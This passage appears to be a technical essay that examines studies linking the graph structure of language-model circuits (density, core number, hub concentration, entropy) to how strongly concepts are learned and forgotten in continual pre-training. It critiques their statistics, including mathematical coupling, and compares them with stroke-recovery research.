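Entropy is highest when all edges matter equally and falls as importance concentrates on a few. Ou and colleagues found that entropy fell throughout training in all four of their models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium, and one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. They interpret the slowdown as a shift from forming a circuit to refining it.

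The four edges in the velk's circuit have scores of 7, 6, 4 and 3, so their shares are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. With natural logarithms, the entropy of these shares is 1.34. The maximum for four edges is log 4, or 1.39, so importance is spread almost evenly across the edges.

Entropy doesn't measure how the edges are connected. The twin triangles and the chorded ring each have seven edges, so if all the edges in each are equally important, both have an entropy of log 7, or 1.95. A star whose edges have equal scores also has the highest possible entropy for its number of edges, even though they all meet at one hub. The two studies therefore mean different things by "more centralised". Ou and colleagues use it for circuits in which a few edges have most of the importance, and Yao and colleagues use it for circuits in which a few components have most of the structural influence.

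Entropy also rises with the number of edges. The entropy of the dorv's three-edge circuit can't exceed log 3, or 1.10, so the circuit would look more centralised than the velk's however its scores were distributed. This wasn't a problem for Ou and colleagues, who gave every circuit in a model the same number of edges. When circuits vary in size, as in the concept study, dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of edges makes the values easier to compare.

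### Choices that change the results

Unlike the example graphs, a real circuit has directed edges that never form a loop, because signals only pass from earlier components to later ones. Under the usual definition for directed graphs, a node's eigenvector centrality depends on the nodes that send edges to it. The input receives no edges, so its score must be zero. Components that receive signals only from the input then also score zero, and so on through to the output. igraph therefore treats the measure as undefined for such graphs and returns zero for every node.

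Yao and colleagues don't state whether they kept the direction of the edges. They almost certainly dropped it, at least for eigenvector centrality, because their values for that measure vary from concept to concept. Without direction, a component that receives signals from twenty others looks the same as one that sends signals to twenty others.

Direction matters for global efficiency too. Suppose two heads in the same layer both receive signals from the input. They are two steps apart if direction is ignored, but no signal can pass between them. NetworkX's *global_efficiency* function is for undirected graphs, while igraph's function keeps direction by default, according to the manual page *Efficiency of a graph*. Two researchers could therefore get different values from the same circuit without deliberately choosing whether to count direction.

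Core numbers don't have this problem, because NetworkX adds a node's incoming and outgoing edges together. Under a stricter definition that required every node to have an incoming edge from within the core, the core would always be empty, because any part of a graph without loops has at least one node with no incoming edges from the rest of that part.

Density depends on which edges count as possible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which makes 158 nodes with the input and output. These are three ways of counting:

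| What counts as a possible edge | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Every pair of nodes, in both directions | 24,806 |
| Every pair of nodes, once | 12,403 |
| Only pairs that the model can connect | 11,611 |

The usual density formula for directed graphs counts possible connections in both directions, including backward connections that can't exist. This makes every density half what it would be if each pair of nodes were counted once, but it doesn't change the rankings of concepts that the study compares.

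Leaving pairs of heads in the same layer out of the count of possible edges can change how circuits rank by density. Suppose a circuit has an input, an output and ten heads, all in one layer. Only 21 of the 66 pairs can be connected: the input to each head, each head to the output, and the input to the output. A circuit with all 21 edges is as dense as possible, but the standard formula gives it a density of 0.32. If each head were in a different layer, all 66 edges would be possible and the density could reach 1. The standard formula therefore sets a lower maximum density for circuits with heads in the same layer.

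Two components can also have several edges between them. Each attention head has three separate inputs, called the query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions in the text the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. An earlier component can affect any of the three, so it has three edges to the head. This is why Hanna and colleagues counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, although only 11,611 pairs of components can connect.

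A researcher can merge these edges into one or count them separately. Counting them separately gives more weight to connections between components and heads, and can raise density above 1. Density is ill-defined for such graphs, according to the manual page for igraph's *edge_density* function, and NetworkX's functions for eigenvector centrality and core numbers don't accept these graphs. The revised paper therefore probably merges the edges, but it doesn't make this clear.

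### Which nodes to keep

The choice with the largest effect is probably whether to keep nodes that have no edges in the circuit. Suppose a model has ten nodes, and one concept's circuit has seven edges among six of them, while another's has nine edges among eight.

| Nodes included | Density with 7 edges | Density with 9 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the circuit | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/28 = 0.32 |
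| All ten in the model | 7/45 = 0.16 | 9/45 = 0.20 |

The ranking of concepts by density reverses if every circuit keeps all the model's nodes. Density is then the number of edges divided by a constant, so ranking concepts by density is the same as ranking them by circuit size.

Hanna and colleagues drop components that don't connect to both the input and the output. Yao and colleagues don't describe this step, but two of their results suggest they also left out unused components.

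A comparison with random graphs suggests that the graphs did not all keep every node in the model. For each circuit, the researchers drew the same number of edges at random and computed the same measures. The random graphs' densities had almost no correlation with learning or forgetting, unlike those of the real circuits. If all the graphs had kept every node, each random graph would have had the same density as its circuit, and the correlations would have been identical.

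The other is the size of their eigenvector centrality values, which are about 0.040 for GPT-2 and 0.027 for LLaMA. GPT-2 Large has 758 nodes, counting the input and output. The paper doesn't specify how it scaled the scores, but if it used NetworkX's scaling, their squares add up to 1. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation could then exceed 1/√758, or 0.036, in a graph with all 758 nodes. A value of 0.040 would require a graph with at most 625 nodes. Differences in circuit size could produce the lower value for LLaMA, so it isn't evidence of weaker hubs.

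If the circuits have several thousand edges, a random graph with the same number of edges would include nearly every component in GPT-2 Large, so its density would depend almost entirely on the number of edges. The density of the random graphs barely correlates with how well the model learns a concept, so the number of edges in a circuit would barely correlate with it either. The correlation between real circuits' density and learning would then have to come mainly from the number of components that the edges connect.

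On that reading, a well-learned concept has a compact circuit, with few components for its number of edges. Such a circuit may contain more alternative routes between its components, as the redundancy explanation requires, or the model may use fewer components for concepts it has learned well. Reporting the numbers of nodes and edges separately would help to distinguish these possibilities. Counting the routes from input to output that share no edges would test redundancy more directly. The velk's circuit has a density of 0.67 but only one such route, because every route begins with the same edge.

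## How strongly structure tracks learning and forgetting

Density can be useful to a trainer, even if it is unclear what it measures, if it ranks concepts in roughly the same order as their gains or losses in training. Yao and colleagues tested whether each of the four structural measures does this in the revised version of their paper, using 500 concepts in each of their four models.

### Points gained and points lost

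The right answer's logit is ℓ₀ before training, ℓ₁ after stage 1 and ℓ₂ after stage 2. A concept's learning degree is the average of ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ over its facts, and its forgetting degree is the average of ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.

Suppose the velk has these three facts:

| Fact | ℓ₀ | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A velk can run | 5 | 21 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| A velk has a tail | 7 | 19 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
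| A velk lives in a barn | 3 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Average | 5 | 18 | 2 | 13 | 16 |

The velk's learning degree is 13 and its forgetting degree is 16. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net change over both stages, −3, so the right answers end up with lower scores than they had before the model was trained on the word "velk".

Both quantities are measured in points, so a concept can "forget more" than another and still keep a larger share of what it gained. A concept that gains 20 points and loses 10 has a forgetting degree of 10 but keeps half its gain, while one that gains 5 points and loses them all has a forgetting degree of only 5.

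### Rank correlation

To compare structure with gains and losses, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces each value with its place in the ranking and measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a concept's two ranks and there are no ties:

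- ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of concepts. This is an example with five invented ones:

| Concept | Rank by density | Rank by learning degree | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| velk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dorv | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| prit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| sulm | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| tanch | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. This correlation is slightly higher than any the study found for density in its main experiment, even though two concepts are each two positions out of place.

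Spearman's correlation suits this study because it compares ranks. It measures whether concepts with denser circuits tend to gain more points, without assuming that gains are proportional to density, which nothing suggests. Using ranks also keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result.

### The results in four models

Each cell of this table gives the correlation with learning degree, followed by the correlation with forgetting degree.

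| Model | Density | Mean core number | Hub concentration | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.447 / 0.459 | 0.447 / 0.459 | 0.440 / 0.446 | 0.409 / 0.432 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.399 / 0.411 | 0.375 / 0.381 | 0.163 / 0.175 | 0.332 / 0.372 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.349 / 0.386 | 0.349 / 0.389 | 0.148 / 0.182 | 0.201 / 0.207 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.333 / 0.416 | 0.319 / 0.409 | 0.328 / 0.394 | 0.285 / 0.304 |

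All 32 correlations are positive. If structure and learning were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the weakest, 0.148, would arise in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 500 concepts. But with this many concepts, even a weak relationship can easily be statistically significant, so the size of the correlations matters more.

With 500 concepts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.447 runs from about 0.37 to 0.52, so most of the differences between the measures in GPT-2 Large are too small to interpret. The interval includes only the uncertainty from sampling concepts. A new training run or new prompts would add more.

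The four measures also aren't independent confirmations. In both GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-3.1-8B, density and mean core number have nearly identical correlations, which suggests that they rank the concepts in nearly the same order. Global efficiency should also follow density closely if most components in a circuit connect to the input.

Hub concentration is the exception. Its correlations are about as strong as density's in GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B-Base but much weaker in the two LLaMA models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to its narrow range in LLaMA, where the values are uniformly small. A narrow range alone wouldn't weaken a rank correlation, because compressing the values leaves their order unchanged. It would do so only if the random error in each value didn't shrink too, since the error would then affect the ranking more. That is plausible here because each circuit is based on about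 three prompts.

Hub concentration also depends more on the threshold. The next table gives the correlations in GPT-2 Large when circuits must keep 80% of the model's performance instead of 70%, along with two sets of baselines.

| Measure in GPT-2 Large | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Density, 80% threshold | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mean core number, 80% threshold | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Hub concentration, 80% threshold | 0.32 | 0.33 |
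| Global efficiency, 80% threshold | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average attribution score | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of attribution scores | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Highest attribution score | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Density of random graphs | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Mean core number of random graphs | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Hub concentration of random graphs | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Global efficiency of random graphs | −0.06 | −0.08 |

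Raising the threshold lowers the correlation between hub concentration and learning from 0.44 to 0.32, but slightly raises the correlation between density and learning. The evidence that well-learned concepts have denser circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have more centralised ones.

The attribution scores are the edges' EAP-IG scores. Some correlation with learning is to be expected, since a model that scores the right answer far above the alternatives has a larger gap to attribute to its edges. Density uses the scores only to determine which edges belong to the circuit, yet it is a clearly better predictor than their average. The arrangement of the edges thus seems to carry information that their average strength doesn't. The baselines are fairly weak, though, because neither set includes ℓ₁, the score that the model already gives the right answer after stage 1.

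Hub concentration and mean core number, for example, still correlated positively with both learning and forgetting when log probabilities replaced logits. In the longer run, which repeated both stages, the highest correlation with learning degree was 0.512, up from 0.447. Yao and colleagues suggest that repeated training may lead the model to reuse or consolidate earlier structure. The increase is small enough to be chance, so the longer run is better evidence that the relationship persists than that it grows.

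### What a correlation of 0.45 is worth

With 500 concepts, a correlation of 0.45 still leaves large errors in the ranking. The formula for ρ gives the typical distance between a concept's two ranks, measured as the root mean square:

- typical distance = √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6)

At ρ = 0.45, a concept's rank predicted from density is typically off by 151 places, compared with 204 for a random ranking. This is too imprecise to predict that a particular concept will come about 50th, but density can help a trainer select a group of concepts.

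The table below shows expected values if structure and gains, after rescaling, follow a bivariate normal distribution (the standard bell-shaped model for two related quantities). The second column gives the chance that, of two random concepts, the one with the higher structural value also gains more. The last two columns cover the 100 concepts with the highest structural values.

| Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Among the 100 largest gains | Among the 100 smallest gains |
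|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.15 (hub concentration in LLaMA-3.1-8B) | 55% | 26 | 14 |
| 0.27 (average attribution score in GPT-2 Large) | 59% | 32 | 10 |
| 0.33 (density in Qwen3-4B-Base) | 61% | 35 | 8 |
| 0.45 (density in GPT-2 Large) | 65% | 42 | 5 |

The correlations with forgetting are similar, so the table also applies to losses. Suppose a trainer can give extra practice to 100 of the 500 concepts and wants to reach the 100 that will lose the most points. Choosing at random would reach about 20 of them. Choosing the concepts with the densest circuits in GPT-2 Large would reach about 42, but the other 58 or so would get no extra practice.

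Using only about three facts per concept introduces random error, which may make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. But a trainer who measures density from the same few prompts would face the same error, so the observed correlation is a better indication of how useful density would be in practice.

### Strongly learned concepts lose more

Measuring losses in points, Yao and colleagues found that the concepts that gained more in stage 1 also tended to lose more in stage 2. This held in all four models, in the longer run and with log probabilities.

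They describe it as a trade-off between how strongly a model acquires a concept and how stable the concept is afterwards. They also checked whether a ceiling effect could explain the relationship, with the most strongly learned concepts all reaching the same high score and having similar losses. But among the fifth of concepts with the highest learning degrees in GPT-2 Large, both final scores and losses varied widely. The researchers conclude that the relationship reflects how the model encodes concepts.

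The variation rules out a uniform ceiling, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. These concepts scored an average of 21.27 after stage 1 and lost an average of 20.95, which left an average score of only about 0.3 after stage 2. If later training lowers most scores to a similar low level, the concepts with the highest scores will lose the most points regardless of circuit structure. The two degrees are also linked arithmetically, because both include ℓ₁.

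In the table of results, every measure has a slightly higher correlation with forgetting than with learning, in every model. The largest difference is in Qwen3-4B-Base, where mean core number correlates 0.319 with learning and 0.409 with forgetting. The difference for density is almost as large. This might be because dense circuits are especially fragile, but it might also be because density reflects ℓ₁ more closely than it reflects the gain from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁.

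### How circuits change during training

The correlations compare concepts with one another. The researchers also extracted circuits at many points during training and averaged each structural measure over all concepts.

In stage 1, all four measures rose sharply for about the first one and a half of ten passes through the data. They then climbed slowly, with small fluctuations, and levelled off after about the fifth pass. In stage 2, all four rose briefly, then gradually fell and settled.

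The rise in stage 1 fits the comparison between concepts, since circuits become denser as the model learns and the best-learned concepts have the densest circuits. But the beginning of the curve is hard to interpret. Before training, the model has learned nothing about whether a velk can run or float, so the average logit difference should be close to zero. A circuit then needs to preserve only 70% of a tiny difference, and many unrelated sets of edges might do that. Part of the early rise may therefore come from the method starting to find a real circuit, not from an existing circuit becoming denser.

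The brief rise in density in stage 2 is more surprising. Yao and colleagues suggest that circuits for the old concepts become temporarily entangled with the new knowledge, and that the later fall reflects a weaker representation of the old concepts. If the scores of the old answers fall from the first steps of stage 2, as one would expect, density and scores briefly move in opposite directions, which would be evidence that density doesn't simply measure the same thing as the score. Plotting both for the same concepts at the same steps would show whether this happens.

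### Formation and refinement

Ou and colleagues also tracked circuits during training, using invented people with five attributes each, such as a birth date and an employer. The circuits' edges and components became steadily more similar to those of the final circuit. After the turning point, when circuit entropy began to fall more slowly, the set of edges changed less, but the circuits' performance improved rapidly.

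To test how much the choice of edges matters, the researchers took GPT-2 Small's circuits from four moments in training: the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end. They ran the model from every stage of training with only the edges of each circuit, and measured how often the right answer was among the ten most likely next tokens. Before the turning point, performance didn't change for any of the four circuits. Afterwards all of them improved, but the two later circuits ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones.

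Because every circuit had 8,000 edges and all circuits used the same weights at any given moment, the difference must come from which edges they included. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the layout directly. Still, the early layouts came from a model that had learned little about these people, so the method had little information for choosing edges. The experiment shows that later circuits capture more of what a trained model does, but not that a model would learn better if training gave it a different layout.

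Mover heads, attention heads that carry the answer to the position where the model must produce it, were almost absent from the circuits at first and became more common until the turning point. Relation heads, which respond to the kind of fact in question, became rarer, and a growing share of the active edges came from the middle and later layers. Ou and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to extract answers in these layers, then improves its representation of each person in the earlier ones.

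If that is right, structure can't track all of a model's learning over time, because the model continues to learn in the later phase while the layout is nearly fixed. The four measures used by Yao and colleagues likewise levelled off about halfway through stage 1. Comparing densities at the end of training might still reveal differences between concepts, but tracking one concept's density would show little about its progress once the layout is nearly fixed.

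Two other results from Ou and colleagues suggest that factors besides structure matter. Circuits for facts that occurred often in the training text performed better than circuits for rare facts. Tests of the circuits on facts of a different frequency suggested that rare facts did badly because the model represented them poorly, not because their circuits were incapable of performing better. The model also learned new facts about people it already knew more efficiently than facts about new people. The concept experiment held the frequency of facts in its training text constant, but some invented concepts may still have resembled things the model knew.

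### Why density can rise while importance concentrates

In one of the two studies, circuits gain connections relative to their size, and in the other, a few connections come to hold most of the importance. Both changes can happen in the same circuit at once, because density depends only on which connections are present, while entropy depends on how importance is spread over them.

Suppose a circuit has 12 equally important edges connecting ten components early in training. Later it still has 12 edges, but they connect only seven components. Two edges now account for 25% of the total importance each, and the other ten account for 5% each.

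| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 12 | 12 |
| Components | 10 | 7 |
| Density | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Edges per component | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit on hub concentration | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Entropy | 2.48 | 2.19 |

Density more than doubles while entropy falls. A circuit with more edges per component can also have a higher mean core number, and global efficiency usually rises with density. Hub concentration can rise further in a smaller graph because its upper limit is higher. All four measures could therefore increase together as the model relies on fewer components. The comparison with random graphs suggested the same about well-learned concepts.

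The rules for choosing edges also affect what each study can detect. Ou and colleagues fix the number of edges in a circuit, so its density can change only if the number of components changes. In Yao and colleagues' circuits, both numbers can change. Counting components and edges at each checkpoint in both studies would show whether they observed the same process.

Other work supports the idea that learning can narrow the set of components a model relies on. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. On a simple task called sparse parity, this change happened as a sparse subnetwork came to dominate the network's predictions. The subnetwork was sparse in that it used only a small part of the whole network. Such a subnetwork can still have many connections among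 its own components, so the result doesn't conflict with rising density.

A similar narrowing seems to happen in a much larger model, OLMo-7B. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues) classified the model's attention heads and MLPs by how specialised their role in recalling facts was. The model relied at first on general-purpose components, which became more specialised as training went on. These results come from the model's original training, which involves learning far more than 3,075 facts, so the timing may differ in continual pre-training.

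In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Of the earlier studies, this one did the most to establish circuits as something to follow through training. Abilities and the components behind them emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The attention heads that did a particular job sometimes changed, but the overall procedure stayed the same.

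If one attention head takes over another's function, the circuit's edges change but its density may not, so a summary measure such as density could be more stable than the circuit it describes. Tigges and colleagues conclude that analyses of small models can remain useful after more training and at larger scale. The evidence that this holds for concept circuits is mixed. The correlations have the same sign in all four models, but within the LLaMA family, the correlation between global efficiency and learning is 0.332 in the smaller model and 0.201 in the larger one.

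### Circuit stability

Another line of research asks whether a model uses the same edges for different parts of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this circuit stability. Instead of choosing a set of edges, Sun gives every edge in the model a score, the average change in performance when that edge is removed. The task is then divided into subtasks, each with its own scores:

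- c_s(e) = average over subtask *s* of (performance measure without edge *e* − performance measure of the full model)
- stability = average of ρ(c_s, c_t) over pairs of subtasks *s* and *t*

Here ρ is again Spearman's correlation, but it compares rankings of edges, not of concepts. If the task can be divided in several ways, the method uses the division with the lowest average. It needs no cut-off, so there is no need to decide how much performance a circuit must preserve. But it gives the order of thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of the important ones, and much of the order among the unimportant edges may be noise.

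Sun tested the idea on addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with over 79,000 edges. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. Edge rankings for problems with the longer number first agreed poorly with rankings for problems with it second, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also differed between the two, in some cases by more than 20%.

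*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, extends this to learning and forgetting. It proposes that grokking occurs when circuit stability across subtasks rises, and that forgetting occurs when this stability falls. It reports supporting evidence from LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the models in the concept study, on factual retrieval, logical and commonsense reasoning, and bias tests.

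A concept could easily score high on density and low on stability, or the reverse. A model might use dense circuits for all of a velk's facts but rely on different edges for each, or use the same sparse circuit for all of them. The workshop paper's hypothesis also concerns when a model forgets a task, while the correlations of Yao and colleagues concern which concepts it forgets most. A fall in stability during forgetting could alert a trainer that damage is under way, but it could forecast the loss only if it came first. Researchers could compare the two measures as forecasts by computing both at the end of stage 1 and checking which better predicts the losses in stage 2. That would require more than three facts per concept, because three facts allow only three comparisons between single-fact subtasks.

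## Testing whether structure forecasts forgetting or only reflects strong learning

A circuit's structure helps forecast forgetting only if it improves on a forecast made from the model's scores at the end of stage 1 alone. The correlations in the main experiment can't show this, because ℓ₁, the right answer's score after stage 1, is part of both the learning degree (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) and the forgetting degree (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). A structural measure that tracked only ℓ₁ would correlate with both.

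### One score in both measures

Suppose that each concept's three scores are random numbers, drawn separately from the same distribution. No concept is then easier to learn or to forget than any other. But a concept that happens to draw a high ℓ₁ will show both a large gain and a large loss. If σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the three scores across concepts, the correlation between gain and loss is:

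- correlation = σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)(σ₁² + σ₂²))

If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ each have half the standard deviation of ℓ₁, it rises to 0.8. Chance alone can therefore produce a strong correlation between learning and forgetting.

The same thing happens with a structural measure. Suppose density has a correlation of *r* with ℓ₁ and none with ℓ₀ or ℓ₂, and that the three scores are still independent of one another. Then:

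- correlation with learning degree = r × σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)
- correlation with forgetting degree = r × σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If *r* is 0.5 and ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ again vary half as much as ℓ₁, both correlations are 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. Density's actual correlations in GPT-2 Large, 0.447 and 0.459, are almost the same. The match is partly luck, since the inputs are invented and the study used rank correlations, which would be about 0.43 here if the data followed a normal distribution. Still, density could have correlations like these even if it had no connection to what happens in stage 2.

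The formulas also explain why the correlations with forgetting are slightly higher than those with learning. This would happen if scores varied less after stage 2 than before training. For example, a correlation of 0.43 between density and ℓ₁ would produce the Qwen3-4B-Base correlations of 0.333 with learning and 0.416 with forgetting if the standard deviations of ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ were 84% and 30% of that of ℓ₁. The pattern therefore needn't mean that dense circuits are fragile.

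Structure and score are also linked because the 70% threshold for a circuit applies to the logit difference, which includes the right answer's logit.

### The same problem in stroke research

Statisticians call this problem mathematical coupling. It arises when two correlated variables share a source of variation, according to *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation. The usual example is the correlation between a starting score and the change from it. Clifton and Clifton (2019) derive this correlation for clinical trials in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* and find it is usually negative.

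Researchers studying recovery from stroke have argued over coupling. Several studies had found that most patients regain about 70% of their lost function, and that a patient's first score explained 80–90% or more of the variance in improvement. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, argued that these figures were probably inflated. Even if the first and final scores are unrelated and vary equally, the first score has a correlation of −0.71 with improvement. As the final scores become less variable, the correlation approaches −1, whatever the real relationship. In the concept study, the correlation produced by coupling is positive because the forgetting degree is the earlier score minus the later one.

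Hope and colleagues found one study that had published individual scores, for 30 patients. Without the seven who recovered much less than the rule predicted, the first score explained 90% of the variance in improvement (r = −0.95) but only 56% of the variance in the final score (r = 0.75). Forecasts of improvement and of the final score were equally accurate, with the same prediction error for every patient. The percentage was higher for improvement only because improvement is the final score minus the first.

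They also used a simple test that would work for concepts. In a simulation, they added 33 points to every patient's first score on a 66-point scale and capped the results at 66. First scores correlated with improvement at −0.90. They then shuffled the final scores among the patients, so that final scores were unrelated to first scores, and the correlation was still −0.88.

For the concept study, researchers could shuffle the values of ℓ₂ among the 500 concepts and recalculate the correlation between density and forgetting, which would require no new training or circuits. If the correlation stayed near 0.459, it would not depend on which concepts the model retained. If it fell clearly, that would mean concepts with dense circuits ended up with a lower ℓ₂ than their ℓ₁ alone implies.

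Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, defend the stroke research against part of this criticism. They argue that a change in how much scores vary is evidence of a real process. If patients' scores are closer together at the end than at the start, the worst-affected patients must have improved more, even if their final scores were unpredictable. In three sets of stroke data, the variance of the final scores was 39%, 7% and 13% of that of the initial scores, a reduction that coupling alone can't produce.

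This defence applies to concepts too. If the scores are closer together after stage 2 than before it, training on the biographies did lower the higher scores more. The tendency for strongly learned concepts to lose more would then be a real effect of later training. But that effect would lower all concepts to a similar level, and we could explain it without any difference between their circuits.

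Coupling can mislead even when the predictor is a physical measurement that contains neither score. *Right hemisphere atrophy rate associates with naming recovery* describes 62 stroke patients who took a picture-naming test scored out of 30. Patients with larger strokes appeared to recover more, with a correlation of 0.41. But patients with small strokes often began near the maximum and had little room to improve. When the researchers left out everyone who began with 25 or more, the correlation among the other 34 was 0.25 and no longer significant. The relationship may still exist, because with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.54. Density may likewise predict the size of the change only because it correlates with the starting point.

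Random error in the starting score adds to the problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that in many trials of blood pressure drugs, patients with very high initial pressure seemed to benefit most, but that the association disappeared under suitable analysis. Some of those patients just had a high reading on the first day. A model's scores also fluctuate from one training step to the next. If the last step of stage 1 happened to favour "run" after "velk", ℓ₁ would be too high, and so would the gain and the loss.

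### Variation among the best-learned concepts

Yao and colleagues found wide variation among the best-learned fifth of concepts, which is evidence against a uniform ceiling, but gains and losses can be coupled without one. In the example with random scores, both vary widely and still have a correlation of 0.5. Selecting concepts by their learning degree also tends to select those with a high ℓ₁, so large losses in this group are unsurprising.

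These concepts ended stage 2 with an average score of only 0.32. If they had all fallen to exactly that score from their earlier scores of 18 to 24, their losses would have ranged from 17.7 to 23.7 points. The losses actually ranged from 14 to 26 points, so the final scores varied. A concept that lost 14 points must have ended at 4 or more, and one that lost 26 must have ended at −2 or less.

A difference of this size is doubtful evidence of better retention. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on a set of real-world facts and then on the biographies, the right answers ended with an average logit of 3.93, and the model ranked only 1.9% of them first. The comparison is rough because the answer words differ between the two datasets. But it suggests that a concept with a score of 4 and one with a score of −2 may both be practically forgotten, and that the gap between them could depend on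 how common the answer words are. Stage 2 destroyed so much knowledge that little was left for comparing how well the model retained different concepts.

A gentler stage 2 would be more informative because concepts would differ in how much the model retained, as well as in how much it lost. Researchers could stop stage 2 when the model has lost about half of its correct answers, or mix in enough old examples to slow the forgetting.

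### When the circuit was extracted

The revised paper presents circuit structure as a possible indicator of future learning and forgetting. Whether structure can predict either depends on when the researchers extracted the circuits. They don't specify the checkpoint for the main correlations, but they probably used circuits from the end of the learning stage, as they did in their two practical tests on real-world facts.

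Circuits from that point can help forecast forgetting but not learning, so a trainer couldn't have used them to find out which concepts would need extra sentences.

Researchers might be able to address this problem by extracting circuits at an early checkpoint, such as after the first of the ten passes. Before stage 1 would be too early, because the model knows nothing about velks. They could test how well each circuit's density at the checkpoint predicts the score at the end of stage 1, and compare that with how well the score after the first pass predicts it. The circuits would be immature, since all four structural measures were still rising sharply at this stage, but a trainer could still act on the result by adding sentences for the remaining nine passes.

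### Other differences between concepts

A third property of a concept might affect both density and learning. One candidate is the kinds of facts the concept has, which differ in more than the wording of their prompts. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on one kind of fact and then on another, facts about parts and wholes gained little from almost any earlier training. The researchers think this is because these facts are easy to learn anyway.

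Concreteness is another possible explanation for the correlation. Yao and colleagues took half of their 1,000 original concepts from a database of concrete objects and half from a list of abstract words. A concept like "dog" has parts, a location and things it can do, while one like "love" is more likely to have synonyms and opposites. The facts still differ in this way even though the concepts have invented names. If the test set contains both types, this difference could account for some of the correlation.

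The number of facts per name matters too, because a name with five facts appears in training five times as often as a name with one. A circuit that supports five answers may also be structured differently from a circuit that supports one.

None of these properties needs a very strong influence to make density and ℓ₁ correlate. If a property correlated at 0.6 with both density and ℓ₁, and the two had no other connection, their correlation with each other would be 0.36. Comparing concepts that have the same kinds and number of facts would remove much of this effect, but each comparison would include fewer concepts, so the researchers would have to combine the results across groups.

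A shared cause can affect several structural measures at once, so similar results across them don't rule out such explanations. How much the measures add to one another depends on how strongly they correlate. If density and hub concentration were uncorrelated in GPT-2 Large, the best combination of them would correlate with learning at 0.63. If they correlated at 0.9, the combination would reach only 0.46, little more than density alone. The paper doesn't include a table of correlations among the four measures, which would show how many separate findings there are.

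Testing more models on the same invented concepts wouldn't remove a confounding property of those concepts. A new set of concepts, with the kinds of facts balanced across them, would be a better replication than a fifth model.

### What the random graphs hold fixed

Random graphs with "the same number of edges" showed near-zero correlations, so Yao and colleagues conclude that generic graph statistics, independent of circuit structure, can't explain their results.

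How much this comparison rules out depends on what else the random graphs had in common with the circuits. Each random graph can't have had both the same number of components and the same number of edges as its circuit, because the densities would then have been identical, and so would their correlation with learning.

The core numbers are another reason for doubt. The random graphs had a mean core number of 38.69 with a standard deviation of 2.42, while the real circuits had a mean of 30.27 and a standard deviation of 16.78. Yao and colleagues describe the random graphs' measures as nearly constant by construction, but a random graph's mean core number depends mostly on its number of edges per component. If the circuits varied greatly in size, and each random graph had as many edges as its corresponding circuit, the random graphs' core numbers should have varied greatly too.

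There are two likely explanations. The circuits may all have had similar numbers of edges and differed mainly in how many components those edges connected. Or the researchers may have given every random graph the same number of edges, whatever the size of the concept's circuit. In both cases the random graphs would differ mostly by chance, so their measurements wouldn't correlate with anything. In the second case, the comparison also wouldn't show whether circuit size explains the correlations, and it would give no reason to think that well-learned concepts have compact circuits.

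A stricter comparison would keep a circuit's components and the number of edges at each one, but change which components connect to which. Researchers repeatedly pick two edges, say from A to B and from C to D, and replace them with edges from A to D and from C to B, if the model allows those connections. Density stays the same, so the comparison can't support any claim about density. It can test whether hub concentration, global efficiency or core number holds information about the pattern of connections beyond the number each component has. If the reshuffled circuits had the same correlations as the originals, the correlations wouldn't depend on that pattern.

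### Answers lost in a multiple-choice test

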